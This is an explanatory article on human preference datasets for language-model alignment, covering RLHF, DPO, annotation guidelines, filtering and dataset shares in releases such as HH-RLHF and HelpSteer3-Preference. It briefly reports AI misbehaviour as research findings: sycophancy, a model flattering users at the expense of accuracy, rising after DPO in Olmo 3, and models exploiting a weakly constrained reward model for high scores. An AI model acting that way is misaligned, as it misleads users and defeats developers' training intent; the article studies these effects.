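# Human feedback datasets for alignment: what a released set of human preference labels can and cannot reveal about a model

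## How preference labels are used to train a language model

A human feedback dataset is a collection of people's judgements about the answers of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the most common form, each entry contains a prompt, two answers and a preference label recording which answer someone judged better. Developers train models on these labels, which affects things such as how long the answers are, how much they hedge and when the model declines a request. A few developers have published some of their labels but kept the rest of their training data private. How much an outsider can infer about a model from such a partial release depends on how the developer used the labels in training.

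### The stages of training

The developer first trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) by running a very large body of text through it and repeatedly adjusting it. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage, which is called pretraining. The pretrained model only continues a text in the style of its sources, so it may respond to a question with more questions. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls it a "document generator". All later training is called post-training.

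Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model to imitate example answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the project that set the pattern for the field. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and used roughly 13,000 prompts in the SFT stage.

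Writing good answers is slow, and for a poem or a tactful refusal there is no single right answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a better one. In the next stage, preference training, the developer therefore collects several answers to a prompt and asks an annotator (a person who gives preference labels) which are better. InstructGPT's contractors did this for about 33,000 prompts. They later preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. That result reflects the SFT stage as well as the preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues also cautioned that the preferences came from a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

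The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), does not use human judgement. The model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as a sum with a known answer or code that must pass a set of tests, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The term comes from Tülu 3, a model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 and trained in the same order, with SFT first, then preference training, then RLVR.

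*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how post-training recipes changed after DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central in January 2025. It reports that many developers of 2026 models train a set of specialist models and then train one final model to match them all. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put post-training and reinforcement learning at 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and 55% at the end of 2026. The estimates do not separate preference training from the rest, and its share may well be small. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, preference training works well for shaping taste but poorly for correctness, and developers often skip it when training models for reasoning and multi-step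 tasks.

### From a preference pair to a score

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Here is an invented one.

| Part of the record | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | How many bones does an adult human have? |
| Chosen answer | An adult has 208 bones. A newborn has more, about 270, because some of them fuse during childhood. |
| Rejected answer | Great question! The adult body has more than 300 bones, and every one of them matters. |

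Both answers are wrong, since the usual count is 206, but an annotator could still sensibly choose the first. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), reproduces a real pair from the public dataset PRISM. The user asks who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is "Jacob Zuma", while the chosen one, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa and includes advice to check a current source. The answers differ in correctness, length and caution, and nobody can tell from one label which of these differences affected the choice.

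Annotators often give a finer judgement than "chosen" or "rejected". Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Almost every developer reduces such scales to two values before training, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training.

To learn from many pairs, a developer needs a rule that connects labels to numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assigns every answer a score, r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

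P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. If the two answers about bones scored 3 and 2, the formula would predict that about 73 annotators in 100 choose the first. Scores of 53 and 52 would give the same prediction. The labels determine the gaps between scores but not the zero point, which is one of several limits on recovering a scoring rule from pairs.

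A reward model is a model that a developer trains on preference labels to give any answer such a score. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from the SFT model by removing the final layer, which predicts tokens, and having the network output a single number. Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected)

With natural logarithms, the loss on a pair is 0.69 when the reward model scores both answers equally, 0.31 when it scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, and 1.31 when it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower. Each adjustment raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the effect is strongest when the reward model had scored the rejected answer higher.

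InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Pairs from the same ranking are so closely correlated that when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it matched those examples at the expense of new ones. A release with many pairs may therefore contain far fewer independent judgements.

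### Two ways to use the pairs

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the pairs to train a reward model, which they then use to train the language model. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. This step needs prompts but no labels. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for it, and no person judged the answers the model wrote during training. The labels therefore affect the language model indirectly, through the reward model's predictions about answers that annotators never saw.

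A reward model's scores reliably predict annotators' preferences only for text resembling what the annotators compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from each score. The penalty grows as the language model's output probabilities drift from those it had at the start of this stage of training, and a setting usually written β controls its strength. If the penalty is too weak, the language model can produce text that scores highly for reasons no annotator would endorse.

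Some developers use the reward model only as a filter. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta used the reward model to pick the best of several answers to each prompt, trained the language model to imitate those answers, and then trained it on preference pairs. Lambert and Timbers count six rounds of this process. Commercial developers normally repeat training, revising the preference data and the reward models as they go, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

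Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not need a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known result that, for any scoring rule, the model that best meets the RLHF objective is the starting model with its probabilities raised for high-scoring answers and lowered for low-scoring ones. They rearranged this relation to express an answer's score as β times the logarithm of a ratio (the answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model), plus a constant for each prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so the constant cancels. A developer can then put the remaining term into the reward model's loss and train the language model itself on the pairs. Each update makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with more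 weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly.

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that DPO only has to widen the margin between the chosen and rejected answers. In practice, the probability of both can fall, with the rejected answer's falling further, and some researchers suspect that the lost probability goes to answers that appear nowhere in the data. The chosen answers in a DPO dataset are therefore a poor guide to the text the trained model will write.

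### AI feedback and on-policy data

Many preference labels come from a model or an automatic rule instead of people, and these are called AI feedback. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute gathered answers to 271,000 prompts from a pool of models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o score them, at a cost of about $10,000. When a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, a rule can label a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected. Lambert reports that most popular datasets for DPO now consist of AI feedback. A model used as a judge has its own biases, such as scoring long answers or text similar to its own more highly. Nobody outside the companies behind the leading commercial models knows their balance of human and AI labels.

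Preference data is called on-policy when the answers being compared came from the model in training or a close relative of it. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were on-policy, between answers from OpenAI's own SFT models. Lambert explains that models differ in how they word things, and that a comparison is more useful when it concerns text the model in training is likely to produce. For this reason, the pool of answers for Tülu 3 included some from its own model.

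More recent work has loosened the requirement. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's next major recipe, took chosen answers from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family and rejected answers from a very small one, on the principle that the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality or origin of either. Neither answer in such a pair shows how the model in training wrote.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested that principle in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, using a small Llama model whose answers contained 5.9 bold section headings on average. When they trained it by SFT to imitate answers with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they instead used DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat an answer with two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Someone who looked only at the chosen answers would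 have predicted a fall, because those answers had fewer headings than the model's usual output. Training on the reversed pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it near 5.9.

The effect seen in the toy task of counting headings carries over to ordinary skills. Geng and colleagues rebuilt Tülu 3's preference data without any strong model, pairing answers from a model of 3 billion parameters with answers from one of 1.5 billion. A model trained on the rebuilt data matched the original's average across 11 benchmarks, though they found that the chosen answers could not be much worse than what the model in training already produced. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained models only on pairs in which both answers were wrong. The resulting models gave answers that were less wrong, and sometimes correct. A false statement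 in a chosen answer is therefore weak evidence that the developer wanted the model to make it, or that the model will.

### What a developer could publish

The labels are one of several things that a developer holds at the end of this process and could publish separately.

| Item | What it would add |
|---|---|
| Preference labels, with prompts and answers | Which answers won, and how winners differed from losers |
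| Labelling guidelines | What the developer told annotators to count as better |
| Annotator records | Who judged which pairs, and how far the results rest on a few people |
| Mixing proportions | How much weight each dataset had in training |
| Reward model | The scores that RLHF pursued, including those for answers nobody labelled |
| Checkpoints (saved copies of the model during training) | How behaviour changed from one stage to the next |

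OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) was an early and fairly generous release. It included more than 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, a description of the model, and code for running its smaller versions. Labs seldom publish the guidelines they give to labelers. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT's contractors but later deleted them, and Lambert now hosts a recovered copy.

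Developers can use a published reward model to train a language model without working directly with the labels behind it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, ran RLHF with a reward model that another team had released. It took its prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness, but did not use that dataset's labels in training. A dataset's appearance in a training recipe therefore does not prove that its labels shaped the model.

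The Allen Institute released Olmo 3's checkpoints along with its data, which lets other researchers experiment on individual training stages. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of methods for detecting training data, used the checkpoints to rerun SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, each from the appropriate starting point. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, at each stage of Olmo 3. The rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through RLVR. Because the preference pairs were also public, the researchers could train on parts of them separately. Training on the 125,000 pairs that preferred a large model's answers to a small one's produced more sycophancy than training on the 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT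 model.

All of those pairs came from AI feedback. Less is public about human labels. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all the human preference data together with the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human-labeled sets from a model developer are NVIDIA's HelpSteer collections.

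## Finding out how the labels were collected

A file of preference pairs rarely shows what instructions the annotators had, which models wrote the answers or how many labels the developer threw away. Each of these affects what a label means. To find this information, a reader needs the documentation, usually a paper or a web page attached to the files.

Two of the better-documented releases are Anthropic's HH-RLHF and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, which contains 40,476 pairs. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic built the first, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built the second.

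### How developers buy labels

A developer can recruit annotators itself, as Anthropic did for HH-RLHF, or pay a vendor to recruit and manage them. Lambert describes a typical purchase in *Preference Data*. The developer and the vendor first agree on labelling guidelines, which can cover many corner cases and priorities. The vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches, over about six weeks for a small contract worth around $500,000. The developer uses the first batches to find problems, and often throws much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week it hopes to see the labels improving its model, but this does not always happen. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that no final model used.

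Guidelines also change during labelling. *Writing great instructions*, advice from the labelling vendor Mercor to its customers, recommends keeping a log of clarifications, because newcomers struggle to follow changes that exist only in a chat channel. Anthropic's researchers discussed difficult cases with their regular workers over Slack, and OpenAI amended its instructions throughout the InstructGPT project. If a release includes a single undated set of guidelines, outsiders can't tell whether a difference between early and late labels came from the annotators, the models or a change in the guidelines.

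The contract may also forbid publication, and Lambert warns that vendors' default terms often do so in the fine print. Interconnects' *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research* gives a first-hand account from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Hugging Face bought labels under several contracts, intending to publish them, but legal discussions delayed some releases and stopped others. The account criticizes vendors for restricting how customers can use labels they have bought.

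A developer may therefore have withheld labels because of a vendor's terms rather than the labels' content. Legal limits can also affect what a developer does publish. NVIDIA used only models whose terms allowed commercial reuse of their answers, and it needed a contract with the French company Mistral to publish answers from two of those models. A reader who does not know about such limits cannot tell whether the published pairs are typical of what the developer collected.

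### Two releases side by side

Anthropic found its workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. NVIDIA bought its labels from two vendors. Scale AI handled general questions, STEM and code, and Translated handled 13 languages other than English.

| | HH-RLHF | HelpSteer3-Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | US-based MTurk workers and Upwork freelancers, with a core group of about 30 | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
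| Selection | A "Masters" qualification on MTurk, then spot checks of workers' writing | A relevant degree for STEM, software engineering experience for code, fluency for other languages |
| Judgements per pair | One | Three to five |
| Scale | Graded buttons between answer A and answer B | Six points, plus "neither response is valid" |
| Each released record | A chosen text and a rejected text | The conversation, both answers, an overall score, and up to three individual scores with reasons |
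| Stated purpose | To test training methods and support research on less harmful models | To train general-purpose reward models, including for commercial use |

A developer's stated purpose for collecting labels helps show how far they represent its own wishes. Bai and colleagues wanted to test their training methods, not to define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let workers interpret these words as they saw fit. A pair from HH-RLHF is therefore poor evidence of Anthropic's policy on a subject, even its policy in 2022. If a developer gives no purpose, readers cannot tell whether the labels express a considered position or only the workers' own preferences.

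Anthropic also checked its workers in an unusual way. At one point about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, and the researchers judged them by the sophistication and variety of their conversations. They guessed that people who wrote well would also choose well. They also tried having workers review one another's conversations, but found that workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. An outsider can use the data to partly test how reliable the resulting labels are.

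### Who wrote the prompts

Anthropic's workers wrote their own prompts for HH-RLHF. For the helpfulness data, they asked the model for advice or for help with any task involving text. For the harmlessness data, they did red teaming, which means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Because paid workers made up the harmful requests, their frequency in the dataset doesn't show how often real users make such requests.

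NVIDIA took its prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The general and STEM prompts came from WildChat-1M, which runs to April 2024. The code and multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, which contains chats that ChatGPT users volunteered before April 2023. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked answers to about 26,600 training prompts from OpenAI's customers and another 6,600 that contractors wrote themselves.

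An annotator who wrote the prompt knows what it was meant to achieve. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their contractors had to infer this for customers' prompts and might have inferred wrongly. But people may favour answers that agree with them, and Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with asking whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. If the documentation does not identify the prompt writers, a preference for agreeable answers is harder to interpret, because the answers may have agreed with the annotator or with someone else.

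The documentation should also list the kinds of prompts that annotators skipped. NVIDIA's guidelines excluded requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and requests for unsafe content even when the user wanted it for a novel. They also excluded questions about the assistant itself and anything that required knowledge of events after July 2024. Someone who searched HelpSteer3-Preference for NVIDIA's views on when a model should refuse a dangerous request would find very little, because the guidelines excluded requests for unsafe content. Without a list of exclusions, a reader can't tell whether the developer filtered out a missing topic, covered it in another dataset or never thought about it.

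To avoid publishing text by ChatGPT, NVIDIA also replaced the chatbot's earlier turns with new ones from models it selected, but kept the user's messages. A user's second message may therefore respond to an answer that no longer appears. Wang and colleagues read about a hundred of these conversations before labelling began and found that unnatural ones were rare. Still, a reader who did not know about the replacement could take a strange follow-up as a sign that the user was confused.

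### Which models wrote the answers

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF in three tranches as its models improved. The sizes below are those that Bai and colleagues reported, in numbers of comparisons.

| Tranche | Source of the answers | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model with 52 billion parameters, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several answers, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
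| Online | A series of RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

Anthropic describes the harmlessness data in its release notes as coming only from the base models, which does not quite match the 2,000 comparisons in the second row. This small discrepancy matters less than the difference between the two columns. Many of the helpfulness pairs compare answers from improved models, while nearly all the harmlessness pairs compare answers from the earliest one. If the chosen answers in the helpfulness data are more polished, the reason may be the models that wrote them rather than what annotators valued in each task.

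During the online phase, Anthropic let its Upwork freelancers edit one of the two model answers, then recorded the edited version as better than the original. These pairs make up less than 10% of the data from that phase. Each line of the released file contains only a chosen and a rejected text, so no field identifies the edited pairs.

NVIDIA generated the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference with 17 models that were popular in August 2024, from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to its own Nemotron 4 with 340 billion. Two different models answered each prompt, but NVIDIA's list of the fields in each record doesn't include the model that wrote each answer. This makes it harder to explain why answers won. For example, if the larger models wrote longer answers and also made fewer mistakes, long answers would win more often even if annotators cared only about mistakes. An analyst who knew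 which model wrote each answer could check for this by comparing long and short answers from the same model.

A reader also needs the models' names to tell whether the data is on-policy for a given model. Wang and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, but the list in their paper includes no Llama models, so none of the answers, chosen or rejected, are samples of that model's behaviour.

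### What the annotators' instructions were

A single rule in the labeling guidelines can change which answer annotators prefer. OpenAI's guidelines for InstructGPT, excerpted by Ouyang and colleagues, ask annotators to judge whether answers are helpful, truthful and harmless. For most tasks, annotators should prefer the more truthful and harmless answer to the more helpful one. They should choose the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task does not seem to be in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law.

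Suppose a user asks for a two-day itinerary in Lisbon. Answer A is a full plan with one wrong opening time, and answer B is accurate but offers three vague suggestions. All three conditions hold, so A should win. If the user instead asks how to space out two medicines, and A is again detailed with one small error while B is vague but accurate, B should win because the task is high-stakes. Someone with only the labels would see the detailed, slightly wrong answer win once and lose once, and might well assume the labels were noisy.

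However, OpenAI wrote this rule for the final evaluation of its models. When the same team labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first, because the alternative required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. Under that instruction, A could win both times. A reader who used the published rule to interpret the training labels would misread them where helpfulness conflicts with truth or safety. It is therefore worth checking whether published guidelines applied to the labels being studied or to another task in the same project.

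Other guidelines leave far more to the annotator. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), a short document partly based on OpenAI's, defines the more helpful answer as "whatever answer you personally find more useful" and doesn't specify whether accuracy or usefulness takes priority. Labels made under such guidelines reveal more about the annotators' tastes and less about any rule the developer wanted a model to learn.

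NVIDIA's guidelines are much longer and rank the criteria. Overall helpfulness comes first, then correctness, clarity, length and complexity of language. One example is a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. An answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong should rank above one that names England and gets both right, because the user mainly wanted the winner. The chosen answer contains more errors than the rejected one, but the label is still correct under the guidelines.

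For code, NVIDIA also asked annotators to consider whether an answer had enough comments and followed established style. Wang and colleagues suspect that this attention to comments and style explains why a reward model trained only on the code pairs did poorly on two benchmarks where the better program is the correct one. It picked the better program 65.5% and 54.8% of the time, while a reward model trained only on the STEM pairs picked it 68.5% and 66.7% of the time. Someone who hadn't seen the guidelines might instead conclude that the annotators could not judge code.

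A more basic problem with the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF is that its labels can be read backwards. Anthropic told workers to pick the more harmful answer, and the conversation then continued from that answer. Bai and colleagues did this so that workers could fully trick the model, but they later advised others against it because the conversations grew steadily worse and gave few examples of a good response to a difficult situation. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes the same workers as labelling the answer "deemed more helpful or harmless". Anthropic's notes on the files use only the words "chosen" and "rejected". A developer who confused the answer the worker picked with the one Anthropic preferred would train a reward model to reward harm. Reading a few dozen pairs before training is a quick way to find out which one "chosen" means.

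Annotators also may not follow their guidelines. In its detailed instructions for the helpfulness task, Anthropic asked workers to check facts and to be very suspicious of any web link. Bai and colleagues still did not expect much fact-checking, and they found that workers often preferred answers with broken links.

### Scales and ties

Some preference labels come from ratings of single answers rather than direct comparisons. Some products, for example, ask users for a thumbs up or down on one answer. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset from 2023, GPT-4 rated answers individually. To turn such ratings into pairs, developers often match the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one and infer the preference from the two scores.

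When annotators do compare answers, their instructions for ties differ in ways that the finished labels conceal.

| Guidelines | What to do when neither answer is better | What happened to the tie |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Choose a button near the middle | Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences |
| InstructGPT | Mark the answers as tied | OpenAI dropped ties before training |
| Lambert's 2023 instructions | Pick 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 8 | The document does not cover this |
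| HelpSteer3-Preference | Slightly prefer the shorter answer | NVIDIA averaged it with the other judgements |

The last of these instructions affects any analysis of length. A label of "slightly better" in HelpSteer3-Preference may mean that the annotator saw a small difference in quality, or that the annotator saw none and followed the rule about length. If short answers win more often among the weak labels, the cause could be NVIDIA's instruction rather than the annotators' preferences. Annotators had to justify each choice in a sentence or two, and these reasons might help to separate the two cases.

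NVIDIA's scale runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and has no 0, so annotators cannot enter a tie. Ties can still appear in the data because the scores are averaged and rounded. If three annotators give −1, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.33, which rounds to 0. Wang and colleagues kept such pairs in the release but left them out when training reward models.

How much of a graded judgement is used depends on the software that reads it. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares the dataset for DPO, uses only the sign of the overall score, so a 1 and a 3 produce identical training pairs. When the score is 0, it enters the first answer as both chosen and rejected. Such a pair has no effect under DPO because both answers always get the same score. Anthropic also gave equal weight to every comparison it kept in HH-RLHF, but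 unlike NVIDIA it left the graded judgements out of the released files, so those files can't be used to separate strong preferences from mild ones.

Even when a dataset includes the grades, they may not be comparable between vendors. Scores cluster around −2 and 2 in the three subsets labelled by Scale AI's annotators, but around 0 in the multilingual subset, labelled by Translated's. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may train its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts, being older and probably simpler, led to answers of more similar quality. Annotators still gave firm judgements on the code prompts, which came from the same older collection, and this weakens the second explanation without ruling it out. Until the cause is known, a 2 from one vendor should not count as the same strength of preference as a 2 from the other.

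### Which labels the developer discarded

Anthropic and NVIDIA both removed many of the pairs in which neither answer was good. Anthropic advised workers to use the middle buttons when the two answers were about equally helpful, especially if both had serious problems, and then dropped the weakest preferences. NVIDIA removed a pair if even one annotator marked both answers as invalid. Neither dataset is therefore a reliable guide to how often the models failed or which of two bad answers people would choose.

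NVIDIA's other filter removed disagreement between annotators. Each pair had three to five judgements. The filter kept the three closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those three differed by more than 2 points. Suppose five annotators scored a pair −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The closest three scores are 1, 2 and 2, and their average of 1.67 rounds to 2. The published record would show three annotators who all preferred the second answer and omit the two who preferred the first, one of them strongly.

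Wang and colleagues state their filtering rules and credit the filtering with part of the high agreement among their annotators. If another developer published the same records without the rules, a reader would probably mistake a split vote for a unanimous one. The reader also couldn't estimate how many contested pairs had been dropped from the dataset, and these are often the most important pairs for someone asking whose preferences a model learned.

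## Finding out how much of the training the dataset represents

A well-documented dataset may still have had little effect on the model a reader wants to understand. To judge its effect, the reader has to find out which model the labels trained, at which stage, and what share of that model's preference data they made up. The dataset's notes often don't cover this, because developers may reuse the labels long after publishing them. The model's technical report is usually a better place to look.

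### Which model the labels trained

A preference dataset is most closely connected to a model when its labels were used to train that model. Olmo 3 is a good example, since the Allen Institute published both the model and its preference pairs. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reuses the pairs for its own experiments and splits them into 258,622 for training and 1,300 for validation. However, the preferences in these pairs all come from AI feedback. The nearest equivalent with human labels is OpenAI's 2020 release, described in its paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, then used the reward model to train summarisers with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The labels are good evidence about those summarisers, but not about OpenAI's later chatbots.

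Bai and colleagues used HH-RLHF to train a family of research models, including reward models in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of their results come from models trained on the first two of the dataset's three tranches, and only the "online" models used all three. Their paper came out before Anthropic's first commercial Claude model, so it cannot show whether Anthropic used the same labels for Claude.

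Developers sometimes disclose that a product was trained on labels collected for research. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the InstructGPT models available to customers were updated versions of the ones in the paper, trained on the same human feedback by a slightly different method. A sentence like this is enough to link the labels to the product, but OpenAI never published the labels.

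Other labels train only a reward model, at least at first. NVIDIA built HelpSteer3-Preference for this purpose. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models by using them to train Llama 3.3, and the result depended heavily on which part of the dataset each reward model was trained on. Before this training, Llama 3.3 scored 62.4 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts. It scored 87.0 after training with a reward model built from the English subsets, but only 69.8 with one built from the multilingual subset. Readers therefore need to know which subsets a developer used, as well as the name of the dataset. They can learn nothing from these labels about Llama 3.3 as Meta released it, because NVIDIA used the labels after that release.

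People also collect preference labels to compare finished models. On the public website LMArena, users submit a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes LMArena's latest public release as containing 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. A vote for a model's answer is not evidence that the model's developer trained it on such votes. But labels collected to compare models can later be used for training. NVIDIA later trained reward models on some of the LMArena votes, and Bai and colleagues trained on comparisons they had collected to rank their own models, along with their other data.

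### Where the labels entered the training

In InstructGPT's recipe, the comparisons were used only to train the reward model for the final stage. Their influence is harder to trace in recent recipes. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on more than 7 million SFT examples, then RLVR in 21 environments, then a separate stage for software engineering, and finally RLHF. The reward model built from human labels was used throughout the RLVR stage as well as in RLHF, so someone who looked only at the RLHF stage would miss part of its influence.

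NVIDIA also trained that reward model to follow written principles, which the company used to guide the model's behaviour on subjects such as safety and its own identity. The model's behaviour on these subjects may therefore come from a principle that no preference pair reflects.

By October 2026, the route from the labels to the model people use had become even longer. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained an "alignment teacher", a specialist in chat and human preferences, mainly through RLHF. The reward model compared each of the teacher's answers with an answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B. In the specialist recipes Lambert describes for 2026, the labels shape a reward model, which shapes a teacher, which is one of several influences on the model people use.

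### Comparing the sizes that developers disclose

The sizes below come from the papers in which the developers first reported them.

| Dataset | Disclosed size | Labels | Guidelines | Model trained with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Public | Excerpt | Smaller version public |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 33,207 prompts, each with 4 to 9 ranked answers | Private | Excerpt, plus a recovered copy | Private |
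| HH-RLHF, 2022 | About 162,000 comparisons | Public | Partly public | Private |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons collected by Meta | Private | Summary | Public |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, 2025 | 40,476 pairs | Public | Public | Nemotron 3 Super is public, but also used other labels |

These numbers are not all in the same unit. Ouyang and colleagues counted prompts for InstructGPT, and their total is slightly smaller than the number of pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. At 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, those prompts would produce between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before OpenAI dropped the ties. The number of judgements per pair also varies. HH-RLHF has four times as many pairs as HelpSteer3-Preference, but only one judgement for each. NVIDIA kept three judgements per pair for HelpSteer3-Preference, or about 121,000 in total, so the two datasets differ less in the amount of human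 work than in the number of pairs.

Second-hand counts can differ from the original. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) lists 176,625 comparisons from OpenAI's summarisation data, nearly three times the figure in the table, probably because OpenAI released evaluation data alongside its 64,832 training comparisons, as the earlier paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, notes. Meta's count for HH-RLHF is 166,353, close to the rounded figures that Bai and colleagues gave.

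### Working out the share

To calculate a dataset's share, a reader needs both its size and the total amount of preference data behind the model. Meta disclosed both for Llama 2. It counted 2,920,903 comparisons from eight sources, if one adds up the rows of its table (the total printed there is 2,919,326, which does not affect the result). For HH-RLHF, the calculation is:

(122,387 helpfulness + 43,966 harmlessness) / 2,920,903 = 5.7%

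Meta's own annotators supplied 48.5% of the comparisons, and Meta never published them. Public datasets supplied the rest, so an outsider can read just over half of the pairs. Measured by amount of text, the share from Meta's private data rises to about 66% and HH-RLHF's falls to about 2%, because Meta's examples were much longer, averaging 799 tokens compared with 252 for HH-RLHF's helpfulness data and 153 for its harmlessness data.

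Meta trained two reward models on different mixtures of the data, so neither figure gives the share used to train each one. The safety reward model used all of HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and all of Meta's own safety data, plus about 10% helpfulness data. The helpfulness reward model used all of Meta's helpfulness data and a sample of everything else. For a reader interested in how Llama 2 refuses requests, HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels therefore deserve more weight than the overall 5.7% suggests.

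The mixture also changed over time. Meta started with the public datasets while it waited for its own labels. These arrived in weekly batches, and Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the model as more came in. It kept the public data to the end because it saw no harm in it. The early versions must have depended more on public labels than the final one did.

Meta also tested how well other reward models could predict its private labels. On its helpfulness comparisons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the Open Assistant project's public reward model was right 53.8% of the time and another public model, SteamSHP-XL, 52.8%. Meta's own helpfulness reward model reached 63.2%. Some of the gap may reflect the public models' smaller size, and GPT-4 reached 58.6% with no training for the task. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat the public half of Llama 2's data as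 a sample of the private half.

NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) on 82,000 preference pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference made up 40,476 of them, or 49%, and the earlier HelpSteer2 about 12%. The remaining 32,000 were in-house data, including pairs that NVIDIA generated by having a stronger model write a bad answer and a weaker model write a good one. Someone with both HelpSteer datasets has about three-fifths of the pairs, but might miss a deliberate attempt to teach the reward model that a fluent answer can be worse.

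The same calculation is impossible for Nemotron 3 Super. NVIDIA trained the reward model on HelpSteer3, on a subset of the LMArena votes, and on "some more recently collected human preference data", but it gives no size for the last of these. Suppose, for illustration, that the subset contained half of the LMArena votes, about 68,000. HelpSteer3-Preference would then be 34% of the total if NVIDIA had collected 10,000 new labels, and under 7% if it had collected 500,000. The dataset contributed to the reward model, but nobody outside NVIDIA can tell how much.

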